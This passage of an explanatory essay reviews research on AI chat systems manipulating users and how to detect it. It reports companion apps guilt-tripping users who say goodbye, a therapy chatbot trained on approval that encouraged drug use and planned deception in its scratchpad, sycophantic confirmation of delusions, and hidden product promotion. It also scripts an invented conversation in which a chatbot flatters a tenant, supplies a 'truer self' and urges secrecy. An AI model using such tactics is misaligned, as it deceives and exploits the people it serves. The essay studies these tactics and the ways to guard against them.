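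Five of the apps answered 37.4% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation (the paper's abstract gives 43%). The companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, or claim that it needed them. Some companions described grabbing the user's arm. The rates were 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never responded this way.

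De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to an AI companion built for the study and then say goodbye. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds if the companion replied with a polite farewell, 42 seconds if it begged them not to leave because it needed them, and 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. The last group sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 for those who received the polite farewell.

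Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after each of the manipulative replies, but enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measures only minutes of use could easily adopt these replies without noticing that they were driving customers away.

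The contrast with Flourish is consistent with companies designing for engagement, but the apps differ in other ways besides how they make money. Several offer a large choice of characters, and a lovesick character in a romance might grab someone's arm whether or not the company profits from it. De Freitas and colleagues inferred the companies' motives from the apps' behaviour and business models. Internal records showing which replies a company tested and why it kept them would be much stronger evidence.

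Engagement also explains only part of the July transcript. The vow never to leave "Inner Exile" behind and the rituals for summoning the other parts would tend to bring the user back to the chat, but touching a tree would not.

### A role or a goal

The main dispute about that transcript was whether ChatGPT was continuing a role-play or pursuing a goal of its own. Reading a model's private reasoning might help settle such a question. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a hidden scratchpad to write in before it replied. In it, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose.

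Earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the notes can't establish that the model had a goal of manipulating someone, even though they literally describe a plan to do so. Williams and colleagues think training had skewed the notes towards justifying whatever earned good ratings. The absence of such notes wouldn't rule out a manipulative goal either.

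A model's behaviour across different situations is better evidence. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use only in people who would reward it with approval, and it showed no sign of having drug use as a goal in itself. A system with its own goal should sometimes pursue it even when the user dislikes it. The July transcript can hardly show this, because the replies that encouraged the user were mostly the same ones that pleased him.

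### How often it happens in real use

The largest study of everyday conversations counted something related to manipulation but not identical to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from a week in December 2025. Anthropic researchers led the study, so the company was examining its own product. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for this to happen, in three forms:

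- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, the system confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgements over to the system. In a severe case, they do so systematically, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a severe case, they do so for many decisions in different parts of life.

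About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for reality distortion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The other two severe forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

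Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and that they later regretted. Both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

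The conversations mostly resembled sycophancy. Claude more often endorsed what users already believed than made something up, and users then asked for more confirmation and built on it. One group of users claimed to be prophets, gods or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". This is a severe version of the first step in the sequence, in which the system endorses a flattering identity, although these users had proposed the identity themselves.

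These rates don't show how often the sequence occurs. They include people who simply wanted Claude to write all their difficult messages. They could also miss the tenant, if the system told her nothing false and she was later glad she had stood up for herself. The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a relationship that developed over months. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a person might call some of the "severe" cases moderate.

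The study also provides further evidence against training on approval. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average where people had visibly acted against their values, but above average where they had come to believe something false. Developers can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but training on those ratings may reward harm that users don't notice.

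Anthropic doesn't train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and let the preference model choose the best. Its choices didn't make such answers much more or less common, so it neither encouraged them nor protected against them.

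### Rules, tests and the law

Developers publish rules against some of this behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes a rule against sycophancy, and the company has promised not to bias ChatGPT's replies through system messages. The sycophancy rule was already in place when OpenAI released the April update that violated it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. Outsiders can hold a company to a published rule, but the model follows it only as far as training has succeeded.

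After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good. This addresses the mistake it made in April, though OpenAI itself decides whether a problem is serious enough to block a launch.

Google included results from the DeepMind evaluation in the document that accompanied Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluation tested real people's beliefs and actions, which is a clear advance on searching transcripts for suspicious phrases. But the studies didn't cover companionship, romance or mental health, where people are most likely to talk about who they are. General tests can also miss a model that behaves badly with only a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot with simulated users, 2% of whom were susceptible, and it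 scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before. Ordinary safety training improved other versions' scores but did little to stop their harmful advice. A useful test would have to include users like the susceptible ones.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers manipulative techniques whose aim or effect is to seriously distort someone's behaviour, as well as the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Because effects count, a regulator need not prove that the company wanted the result, but the threshold of significant harm still applies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues.

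The tenant might meet that threshold if she lost her home, though she would still have to show that the conversation had led her to withhold the rent. A one-minute delay in saying goodbye to a companion app almost certainly wouldn't meet it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that harms too small to matter much to one person could still add up across a society. The Act mentions harm to groups, but a regulator would have to show that the delays added up to significant harm.

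## What the tactic does to coordination and principled action

Harm to individuals can also affect the groups they belong to. The reader who described the four steps worried that the tactic was preventing most coordination and most principled action. That worry combines two claims. The first is that people find it harder to act together after a chat system has influenced each of them privately. The second is that people who learn about the tactic may start to distrust every appeal to identity or commitment, and then be unable to keep promises or act on principle. These claims need separate evidence because the first concerns damage done by the chat system, while the second concerns damage done by people's defence against it.

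### Why joint action needs common knowledge

Suppose the tenant has nine neighbours who depend on the same broken boiler. The landlord can ignore one complaint but not a crowd in his office, so each tenant is willing to go only if enough of the others go. The political scientist Michael Chwe discusses such situations, called coordination problems, in *Rational Ritual* (2001). They differ from free-rider problems, in which people prefer to leave the work to others whatever the others do. Tenants who are confident that enough of the others will go don't need a reward or a threat to join them.

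Giving everyone the same message may not create that confidence. In Chwe's example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to join her for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If both hear the shout but neither knows whether the other heard it, they may both stay on. If one of them sees the other look up, she knows that he heard. But he may not know that she did, so she can't be sure he will get off. The invitation has to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The two colleagues can achieve this by making eye contact, without having to think through each level.

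The same words can therefore have different effects depending on how they reach people. Recipients of an email can see who else received it if all the addresses are visible, but not if they were blind-copied. In 1996, callers working for Bob Dole's presidential campaign telephoned more than 10,000 voters in Iowa to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. But people who saw a commercial knew that many others were watching it, while people who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had.

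Governments can benefit from this difference. Egyptians rioted in 1977 when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread. Later the government gradually shrank the loaves and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice the change in their own bread without knowing how many others had noticed.

A conversation with a chat system is like the phone call or the blind copy. The tenant knows what the system told her, but not whether her neighbours are having similar conversations or what they conclude from them. The system may tell her that they all feel the same way, but she can't check this by asking the system, and her neighbours don't know she was told.

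Changing people's minds in private can also leave them badly mistaken about what others believe. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. A persuader could have won over all of the 15% in private without changing the 72% figure. Such mistakes can collapse quickly once people discover what others think. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, Pinker lists revolutions that seem to come out of nowhere among the things that common knowledge explains.

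The four-step sequence could break up a group while making its members bolder. Suppose a chat system separately persuades each of the ten tenants that they are someone who stands up for themselves. One withholds her rent tonight, another writes to the council, and a third moves out. They have all acted on the same principle, but the landlord can deal with them one by one.

### Ten people and a pledge

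Now suppose that the ten tenants pledge to go to the landlord's office on Friday, and that he will replace the boiler if at least eight turn up. If each keeps the pledge with probability p, and their decisions are independent of each other, the group succeeds with probability

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances that exactly eight, nine and ten people come. The group succeeds 93% of the time if p is 0.90, but only 53% of the time if p is 0.75. This change would be hard to notice in one person's behaviour, since even at 0.75 most people keep their word, but it cuts the group's chance of success by more than two-fifths. These values of p are illustrations. No published experiment seems to have measured how talking to a chat system affects whether people keep a pledge to a group.

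The 53% and 93% figures assume that the tenants act independently. They might instead all get the same advice from one chat system, or walk to the office together. If either all ten come or none do, the group succeeds 75% of the time when p is 0.75, which is much better than 53%, and 90% of the time when p is 0.90, which is slightly worse than 93%.

Influence can also be uneven. The landlord needs only three of the ten tenants to stay at home. Suppose seven tenants still keep the pledge with probability 0.90, but private conversations have lowered the probability for the other three to 0.25. If their decisions are independent, the group succeeds about 34% of the time. All ten would have a chance to answer a public speech against the pledge together, but if the three most hesitant tenants received private messages, the others might not notice until Friday.

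The calculation so far uses a fixed p, but in a coordination problem p depends on what people expect of each other. A tenant who means to go needs at least seven of the other nine to join her. If she thinks each of them will come with probability 0.90, she expects to succeed 95% of the time. At 0.75, this falls to 60%. If she is only willing to go when the chance of success is at least 70%, she stays at home. If her neighbours reason the same way, nobody may go, even though everyone wanted to.

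Private influence could therefore do damage without changing anyone's view of the landlord. The tenant might know only that her neighbours have been talking to chat systems about the dispute, not what they have heard. The pledge is still common knowledge, because they all made it in front of each other, but she no longer knows whether everyone still means it. The ten could restore that knowledge with a short meeting on Thursday evening.

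### A loudspeaker in Mexico

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested how much difference it makes whether people hear a message in public or in private. In 2013 he worked with UNESCO in San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. Its town hall broadcast a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. Steep slopes kept part of the community from hearing the loudspeaker, and this created four groups:

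- Within earshot, randomly chosen households received an invitation to listen together in a cafeteria.
- The other households within earshot could listen from home.
- Out of earshot, randomly chosen households received the soap opera on a CD. The interviewers hinted that they might be the only ones to get it.
- The other households out of earshot received nothing.

Over the next few days, 340 people in 200 households answered a survey. Arias found no evidence that listening to the CD changed attitudes. The public broadcast increased support for gender equality and made people more likely to reject violence against women. People invited to the cafeteria were also about 0.65 standard deviations more inclined than those with the CD to say that the community considered such violence a serious problem.

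The soap opera included the claim that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. People with the CD therefore also heard this claim about their neighbours, but had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it. The tenant is in much the same position when a chat system tells them how everyone in the building feels.

The experiment was small, and only 59 survey respondents lived in households with the CD, so it could have missed a moderate effect of private listening. Whether people could hear the loudspeaker depended on the slopes rather than on random assignment. The two areas looked similar in housing data but may have differed in ways the data didn't cover. Publicity also made people invited to the cafeteria more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, perhaps because they now saw it as a problem the whole community shared.

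Jessica Gottlieb's (2016) experiment in Mali offers some support from another setting. Civics lessons helped voters coordinate only where a large enough share of the commune had received them. But neither experiment shows that private influence always fails, and a chat system, unlike a CD, can answer questions and ask someone to act.

### Sycophancy and making up after a quarrel

Ending a quarrel is often a coordination problem, since each person might apologise if the other would. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how a flattering chat system affects people's willingness to make peace. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

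In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

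When the AI took people's side, they were less willing to repair the conflict, by about 28% and 21% in the imagined cases and 10% (about half a point on the scale) in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they had been right. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Part of the reason may be that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

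These differences don't measure how much harm flattery does compared with no advice. The other group heard that they had behaved badly, which may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured mostly what people said they would do, after a single conversation. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a finding by Dana Calacci, a researcher who wasn't involved in the study, that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model.

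The paper also found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure depends on which people the models are compared with. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), a critic named Meng pointed out that humans are likely to be sycophantic too. The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that no single group of people is a perfect comparison, since users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The choice of comparison group doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which compared one kind of response with another.

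The experiments studied only one side of each quarrel. If both people consult a chat system that takes their side, each may become more certain that the other should apologise first. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the experiment would be simple to run with couples or flatmates.

### When AI helps people act together

Some evidence also goes against the claim that private conversations with AI weaken joint action. The petition trial increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and a movement needs its supporters to act. But people can sign a petition without knowing whether anyone else will, because they lose only a minute if nobody else does. The tenant who goes to her landlord's office alone may make things worse for herself.

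Privacy can even make coordination possible. In *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015), Chwe describes Callisto, a reporting system then in development for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor could privately upload evidence that the system would send to the authorities only if someone else reported the same attacker. Survivors could therefore act together without first finding each other, and nobody had to be the sole accuser.

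AI can also help a group work out what it agrees on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 participants. It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
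2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings as in an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts new ones that take their criticisms into account.
5. They rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

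Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), the first statements weighted minority views about in proportion to their share of the group, while the revised ones tended to give them more weight.

The Habermas Machine also uses what individuals have written and predicts what each of them will accept. But it uses those predictions to choose one text that the whole group can discuss and correct, whereas a chat system that tailors its messages gives each person a different text.

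Agreeing on a statement is much easier than acting on it, and the experiments didn't ask participants to take any risk together. An AI mediator could do harm if its owner secretly favoured certain drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily see how such a system arrives at a statement, which may undermine its legitimacy. They also warn that it may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

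The effect on a group depends mostly on whether its members can later find out what the others heard and decided. A private conversation may strengthen the group if it leads to a public meeting, but probably weakens it if it replaces the meeting.

### Why distrusting every appeal defeats itself

Someone who has read about the four steps might decide never to act on an appeal to their identity or to something they said earlier. But ordinary, respectable practices use the same steps, though not always in the same order:

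| Practice | Identity | Memory | Stance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | "You're someone who keeps your word" | "You were there for me last winter" | "I'll come on Friday" | Turning up when it rains |
| A doctor's oath | A member of the profession | The teachers who trained them | The oath | Treating a patient they dislike |
| Union organising | "People here listen to you" | The last time the manager broke a promise | "We shouldn't accept this" | Voting for a strike |
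| Psychotherapy | "What sort of parent do you want to be?" | A frightening scene from childhood | "I won't shout at my children" | Leaving the room to calm down |

Deep canvassing also asks people to remember something and connect it to a political question, so a rule against these steps would prohibit it too.

Commitments of this kind have also helped people out of situations that none of them could escape alone. Chwe recounts Gerry Mackie's explanation of how footbinding ended in China. Parents bound their daughters' feet because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry as long as everyone else kept up the custom. Reformers founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, which gave each family reason to believe its daughters would still find husbands. The custom had lasted more than 1,000 years and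 ended within a generation, though other changes in China may have contributed. Mackie reports a similar pattern today with female genital cutting, where campaigns to persuade individuals generally fail and public ceremonies in which many villages abandon the practice together succeed.

A parent who distrusted every request for a pledge would have stayed out of these societies, and if enough parents had felt the same, none of them could have stopped. The ten tenants have the same problem on a smaller scale. Reminders like "You said you'd come" appeal to an earlier commitment, and they may keep each person's reliability at 0.90 instead of 0.75. If the tenants treat every reminder as manipulation, they lose much of the benefit of having promised.

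Acting on principle would suffer in the same way, because people who hold a principle let an earlier decision settle what they do now, often when they would rather do something else. Somebody who believes in honesty and finds a wallet has to take the thought "I'm not a thief" seriously, and the reasoning is much the same whether a friend says it or they think of it themselves. Even a person who decides to resist all such appeals has made a commitment and taken on an identity as someone who doesn't fall for them.

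Blanket distrust can also help a manipulator. The landlord might tell each tenant that the neighbours are only playing on their conscience. A tenant who distrusts all such appeals would then stay at home on Friday, and the landlord would get what he wanted without having to defend the state of the boiler.

People could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule, which is to refuse appeals to identity and commitment from chat systems but still accept them from each other. A chat system isn't one of the ten tenants, so ignoring its appeals needn't weaken their promises to each other. But the rule would also exclude some useful appeals, since someone who is giving up smoking may sensibly ask a system to remind them why they wanted to stop. It is also hard to follow when a neighbour's moving message may have come from a chat system, or when the neighbour is sincerely repeating what one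 said, and people who are suspicious of chat systems can then become suspicious of their neighbours.

### Telling fair appeals from unfair ones

If neither the steps nor the speaker can show whether an appeal is legitimate, another feature might. Four possibilities are an open aim, reasons that hold up when shared with others, time to reconsider, and a principle the person already held. Each classifies only some cases correctly.

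A union organiser normally tells people what they are being asked to join. A system with hidden instructions to recruit the tenant for a rent strike doesn't, and she would have good reason to object if she found out. An open aim doesn't rule out exploitation, though. A companion app that begs someone not to leave because it needs them makes its aim plain while exploiting their sympathy. Openness also offers little protection when there is no aim to disclose. If ChatGPT was only continuing a story in July 2025, it could have truthfully denied having any plan for the user, and the denial would not have made him any safer.

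The tenant could ask whether the reasons would still sound good if she repeated them to her neighbours. Immanuel Kant proposed a related test for politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. "You've been brave since you were six" gives the neighbours no reason to think she should withhold her rent, and one of them might ask whether the landlord has ordered the part. Sharing reasons also helps a group coordinate, because everyone knows what the others have heard.

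But the July user published his whole conversation and went on believing in it. People in a crowd can also share bad reasons and make each other more confident. Chwe notes that the same public gathering can strengthen a government or start a revolt against it, so publicity doesn't show which side is right. Some good reasons also can't be shared safely. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may have to keep her plan from everyone who knows him. A better test is whether the reasons would convince someone who has no stake in the decision and is free to object. The woman could tell a lawyer or a friend in another town, and her reasons would convince them.

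Urging a tenant to "tell your landlord tonight" leaves them no time to find out what the law says. But urgency can be justified, as when a friend stops a drunk man from driving home. Time to reconsider also does little to help when the influence is slow, as it was in recovered-memory therapy.

Many people don't use the time they have to reconsider. Jeff Sovern (2014) found that only about 1% of customers cancelled a purchase after receiving written notice that they could, though some of the rest were presumably happy with what they had bought. Promises raise a further problem, because nobody can rely on the tenants' pledge if they can freely change their minds until Friday. Their time to reconsider therefore has to come mainly before they make the pledge, with exceptions for important new facts.

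An appeal seems fairer if it reminds people of what they already believe than if it gives them a new self. ChatGPT failed this test when it invented lost parts of the July user and asked him to take them back. But the tenant's conversation passes, because she already thought that people should stand up for themselves, and the system still led her to a rash decision. The test also excludes honest changes of mind. Some of the parents who pledged to end footbinding had presumably never objected to it before, and they weren't manipulated just because someone had given them a new principle.

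The outsider's version of the sharing test works best on these cases. An outsider would probably have approved of stopping the drunk driver and of the pledge against footbinding, and doubted the rituals, the recovered memories and the advice about the rent. But a few chosen cases can't show that the test works in general. Outsiders also have their own prejudices, and in a society where nearly everyone bound their daughters' feet, most would have advised against the pledge.

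It works well in the tenant's case because an outsider would ask about facts the conversation left out. Her neighbours might know the answers, and one may already have heard from the landlord that the part is coming on Thursday.

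## Cues a user can watch for, and how far they can be trusted

The following conversation is invented. One of the ten tenants has pledged to join Friday's visit to the landlord and asks a chat system to help her write a reminder to the others. By the end she has decided to leave the campaign.

1. The system writes the reminder and adds, "I'm surprised you're part of this. You don't seem like someone who follows a crowd." She says she supposes she isn't. This is the identity step. Nothing in her request supports the guess, but few people would object to it.
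2. It asks whether she can remember, as a very small child, going along with other children and wishing she hadn't. She remembers laughing when her friends teased a boy about his coat. This is the memory step, and nearly everyone could supply something similar.
3. "Part of you knew better, even then," the system writes. "She's the real you, and you've been ignoring her." The tenant hadn't said anything about knowing better. The system has invented a truer self and attached it to a real memory.
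4. It asks whether people should do things just because everyone around them is doing them. She says no. This is the stance.
5. "Then act on that. Tell them tonight that you're out." This is the action.
6. She worries that her neighbours will try to change her mind. The system suggests that she press her thumb into her palm whenever they do, and think of the girl who knew better. This ritual prepares her to treat their reasons as pressure.
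7. Finally, it advises her not to mention the conversation, because the others "wouldn't understand". This keeps it from the people most likely to notice what it left out.

The system never asked why she had joined, whether the visit might work, or what would happen to the other nine if she stayed at home. She may have good reasons to leave, such as a fear of eviction, but none came up. In the earlier example, the system followed the same steps from a different flattering guess and got the opposite result, leading her to confront the landlord alone.

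### Seven cues and their innocent counterparts

The LessWrong reader identified two of the warning signs in this table: an appeal to early childhood and a push to act on a belief. The other cues come from the July transcript and from Lopez's remarks about similar cases. Each cue also has an innocent counterpart.

| Cue | Innocent counterpart | Question that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| An unasked guess about your character | A tutor notices that you learn best from examples | What did I say that supports this, and does the task need it? |
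| A prompt to recall early childhood | Help with a memoir, or an exercise you chose | Would this memory change what I should do now? |
| A "truer self" that the system supplies | A reminder that you said you missed painting | Did I describe this self first? |
| A request to state a stance | Practice for a debate | Is this about my decision, or about a principle nobody rejects? |
| "If you believe that, act on it" | A reminder of a plan you had already thought through | Have we discussed the consequences and the alternatives? |
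| A ritual or reminder | A breathing exercise for panic, or an alarm for medicine | Does it help me do something, or tell me who I'm supposed to be? |
| A request for secrecy | Advice to keep your address private | Whom does the secrecy protect, and may I still tell someone I trust? |

Most of these questions are about whether something in the conversation is relevant to the decision. The tenant can answer them by rereading the conversation, without knowing what the system was built to do. But she is least likely to reread it when a memory has just moved her and she feels sure of herself. There also seems to be no published test of these cues, so nobody knows how often each one appears in manipulative conversations or in innocent ones.

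### How much one cue is worth

If manipulation is rare, even a good cue will appear mostly in innocent conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a cue appears in 80% of manipulative conversations and 2% of the rest. In a million conversations, the cue would appear in 800 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and 19,980 of the 999,000 innocent ones. A user who sees the cue would therefore have about a 4% chance (800 / 20,780) of being in a manipulative conversation.

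The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the user sees any cue, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 999. The cue is 40 times as common in manipulative conversations as in others (0.80 / 0.02), so seeing it multiplies the odds by 40. A second cue with the same frequencies multiplies them by 40 again, to 1,600 to 999, which is a chance of about 62%. This assumes that within each kind of conversation, the first cue makes the second no more or less likely.

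Real cues tend to occur together. Someone who talks to a chat system about a divorce will probably get both remarks about their character and questions about their childhood, because one subject leads to the other. If half of the innocent conversations with the first cue also contain the second, the chance of manipulation when both appear is only about 6%, barely more than with one cue alone.

The whole sequence is better evidence because its parts rarely occur together in this way in innocent conversations. People working on a memoir talk about their character and childhood, but the system has no reason to end by telling them to leave a campaign. People planning a campaign usually get suggestions based on facts about the campaign. In the tenant's conversation, the guess led to the memory, the memory seemed to confirm the guess, and the request to act was based on both. If this sequence appears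 in 40% of manipulative conversations and 0.1% of others, a conversation that contains it has about a 29% chance of being manipulative.

| What the user sees | Manipulative conversations | Innocent conversations | Chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Two independent cues | 640 | 400 | 62% |
| Two cues that often occur together | 640 | 9,990 | 6% |
| The whole chain | 400 | 999 | 29% |

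A user who waits to see the whole chain will miss the 600 manipulative conversations in the million that don't contain it. The chain also takes time to appear, and by then the system may already have asked the user to act.

How common manipulation is on a particular service matters at least as much as the cues. If one in 20 conversations there is manipulative, a single cue raises the chance that a given conversation is manipulative to about 68%. The tenant would therefore learn a lot from finding out that a company working for landlords runs the system.

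What she should do also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A 4% chance of manipulation is far too low for her to accuse anybody or give up using chat systems, but it may be enough to justify a phone call before she breaks a promise to nine people. She would have good reason to make that call even if the chance were zero, because she still lacks the facts. Any manipulation may also not have worked, since conversations with more manipulative cues don't reliably have more effect.

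### What people notice

People often fail to notice steering, at least when they are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them.

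Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any products. Only 22.3% of the people who had talked to the promoting chatbot said it had. Those who noticed identified the promoted books with about 80% accuracy. If we count everyone who noticed nothing as zero, the average accuracy is 17.9%. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, this average fell to 9.5%. The hidden promotion was also less effective, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

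The participants mainly failed to suspect anything, so a list of cues might help by prompting people to look for promotion. It could also make them see promotion that isn't there. The experiment didn't test such a list. Choosing a free book is a relaxed task, and people may be more alert when someone asks them to break a promise.

Emotional language may not be a reliable sign that an AI is changing a user's mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a statement after each message from GPT-5, which argued against their view. Neither emotional nor logical language was clearly linked to how far people's views moved overall. This analysis used only 32 conversations, but the researchers found the same in 750 cases from the debate experiment that had tested personalisation with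 GPT-4. In a separate analysis, people whose views moved a lot tended to have received more emotional messages, so the question is still open.

The ratings also showed that about half of the 84 participants hardly changed their minds. The rest mostly changed their views early, then partly returned to their original ones. The easiest cue to recognise is a request to act, which comes late in the sequence. If people respond to questions about identity as these participants responded to arguments, much of the change will have happened before that request.

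### What software can detect

A program could watch for cues on the user's behalf. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether existing detection methods can show how much a conversation has affected someone. The 1,035 participants, from Britain and the United States, asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In most versions, the researchers instructed the model to pursue a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

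The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier detection studies, some of which had examined film dialogue or courtroom transcripts. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. Models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were wrong by 14 to 17 points on average.

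The detectors may still have recognised manipulative language correctly. Even a perfect detector needn't predict belief change, because people can ignore a guilt trip or be persuaded by an honest argument. But a user who receives an alert from one of these programs learns very little about whether the conversation has changed what they think.

Another test suggests that detection is also difficult. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled the tactics and hidden incentives in 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against the two researchers. The labels were specific, though, since the chatbot could use 17 tactics, and readers might agree more often on whether a reply is manipulative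 at all.

A second AI can still help people without naming the exact tactic. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues had 120 people make four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, each with an AI adviser. Two of the four advisers secretly pushed for a bad choice. For some participants, a second model called a warden read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser and couldn't see its private reasoning or block its messages. The manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it.

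The warden may have had an easier task than the program that labelled tactics, because it only had to detect that an adviser was pushing something the facts didn't support, such as the weaker of two candidates. The tenant's conversation contained hardly any facts about the campaign, so a warden would have had much less evidence to work with.

False alarms were the main drawback. With honest advisers, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. Some of the other false alarms did little harm. For example, when an honest coding assistant requested access to a folder, people often offered to upload specific files instead.

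Half of the advisers in this experiment were manipulative, which is probably a far higher share than people meet in ordinary use. Suppose only one in 1,000 were manipulative and the warden's effects stayed the same. In 10,000 conversations, it would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 860 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the warden would do more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is manipulative. A developer could improve this balance by having the warden warn users only when manipulation is fairly likely, or by using it only for decisions where manipulation would be especially harmful.

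### What warnings achieve

A warning can reduce a conversation's influence without identifying any manipulation in it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some people a few sentences before they discussed politics with a chatbot. These explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The chatbot then usually argued against the person's initial view.

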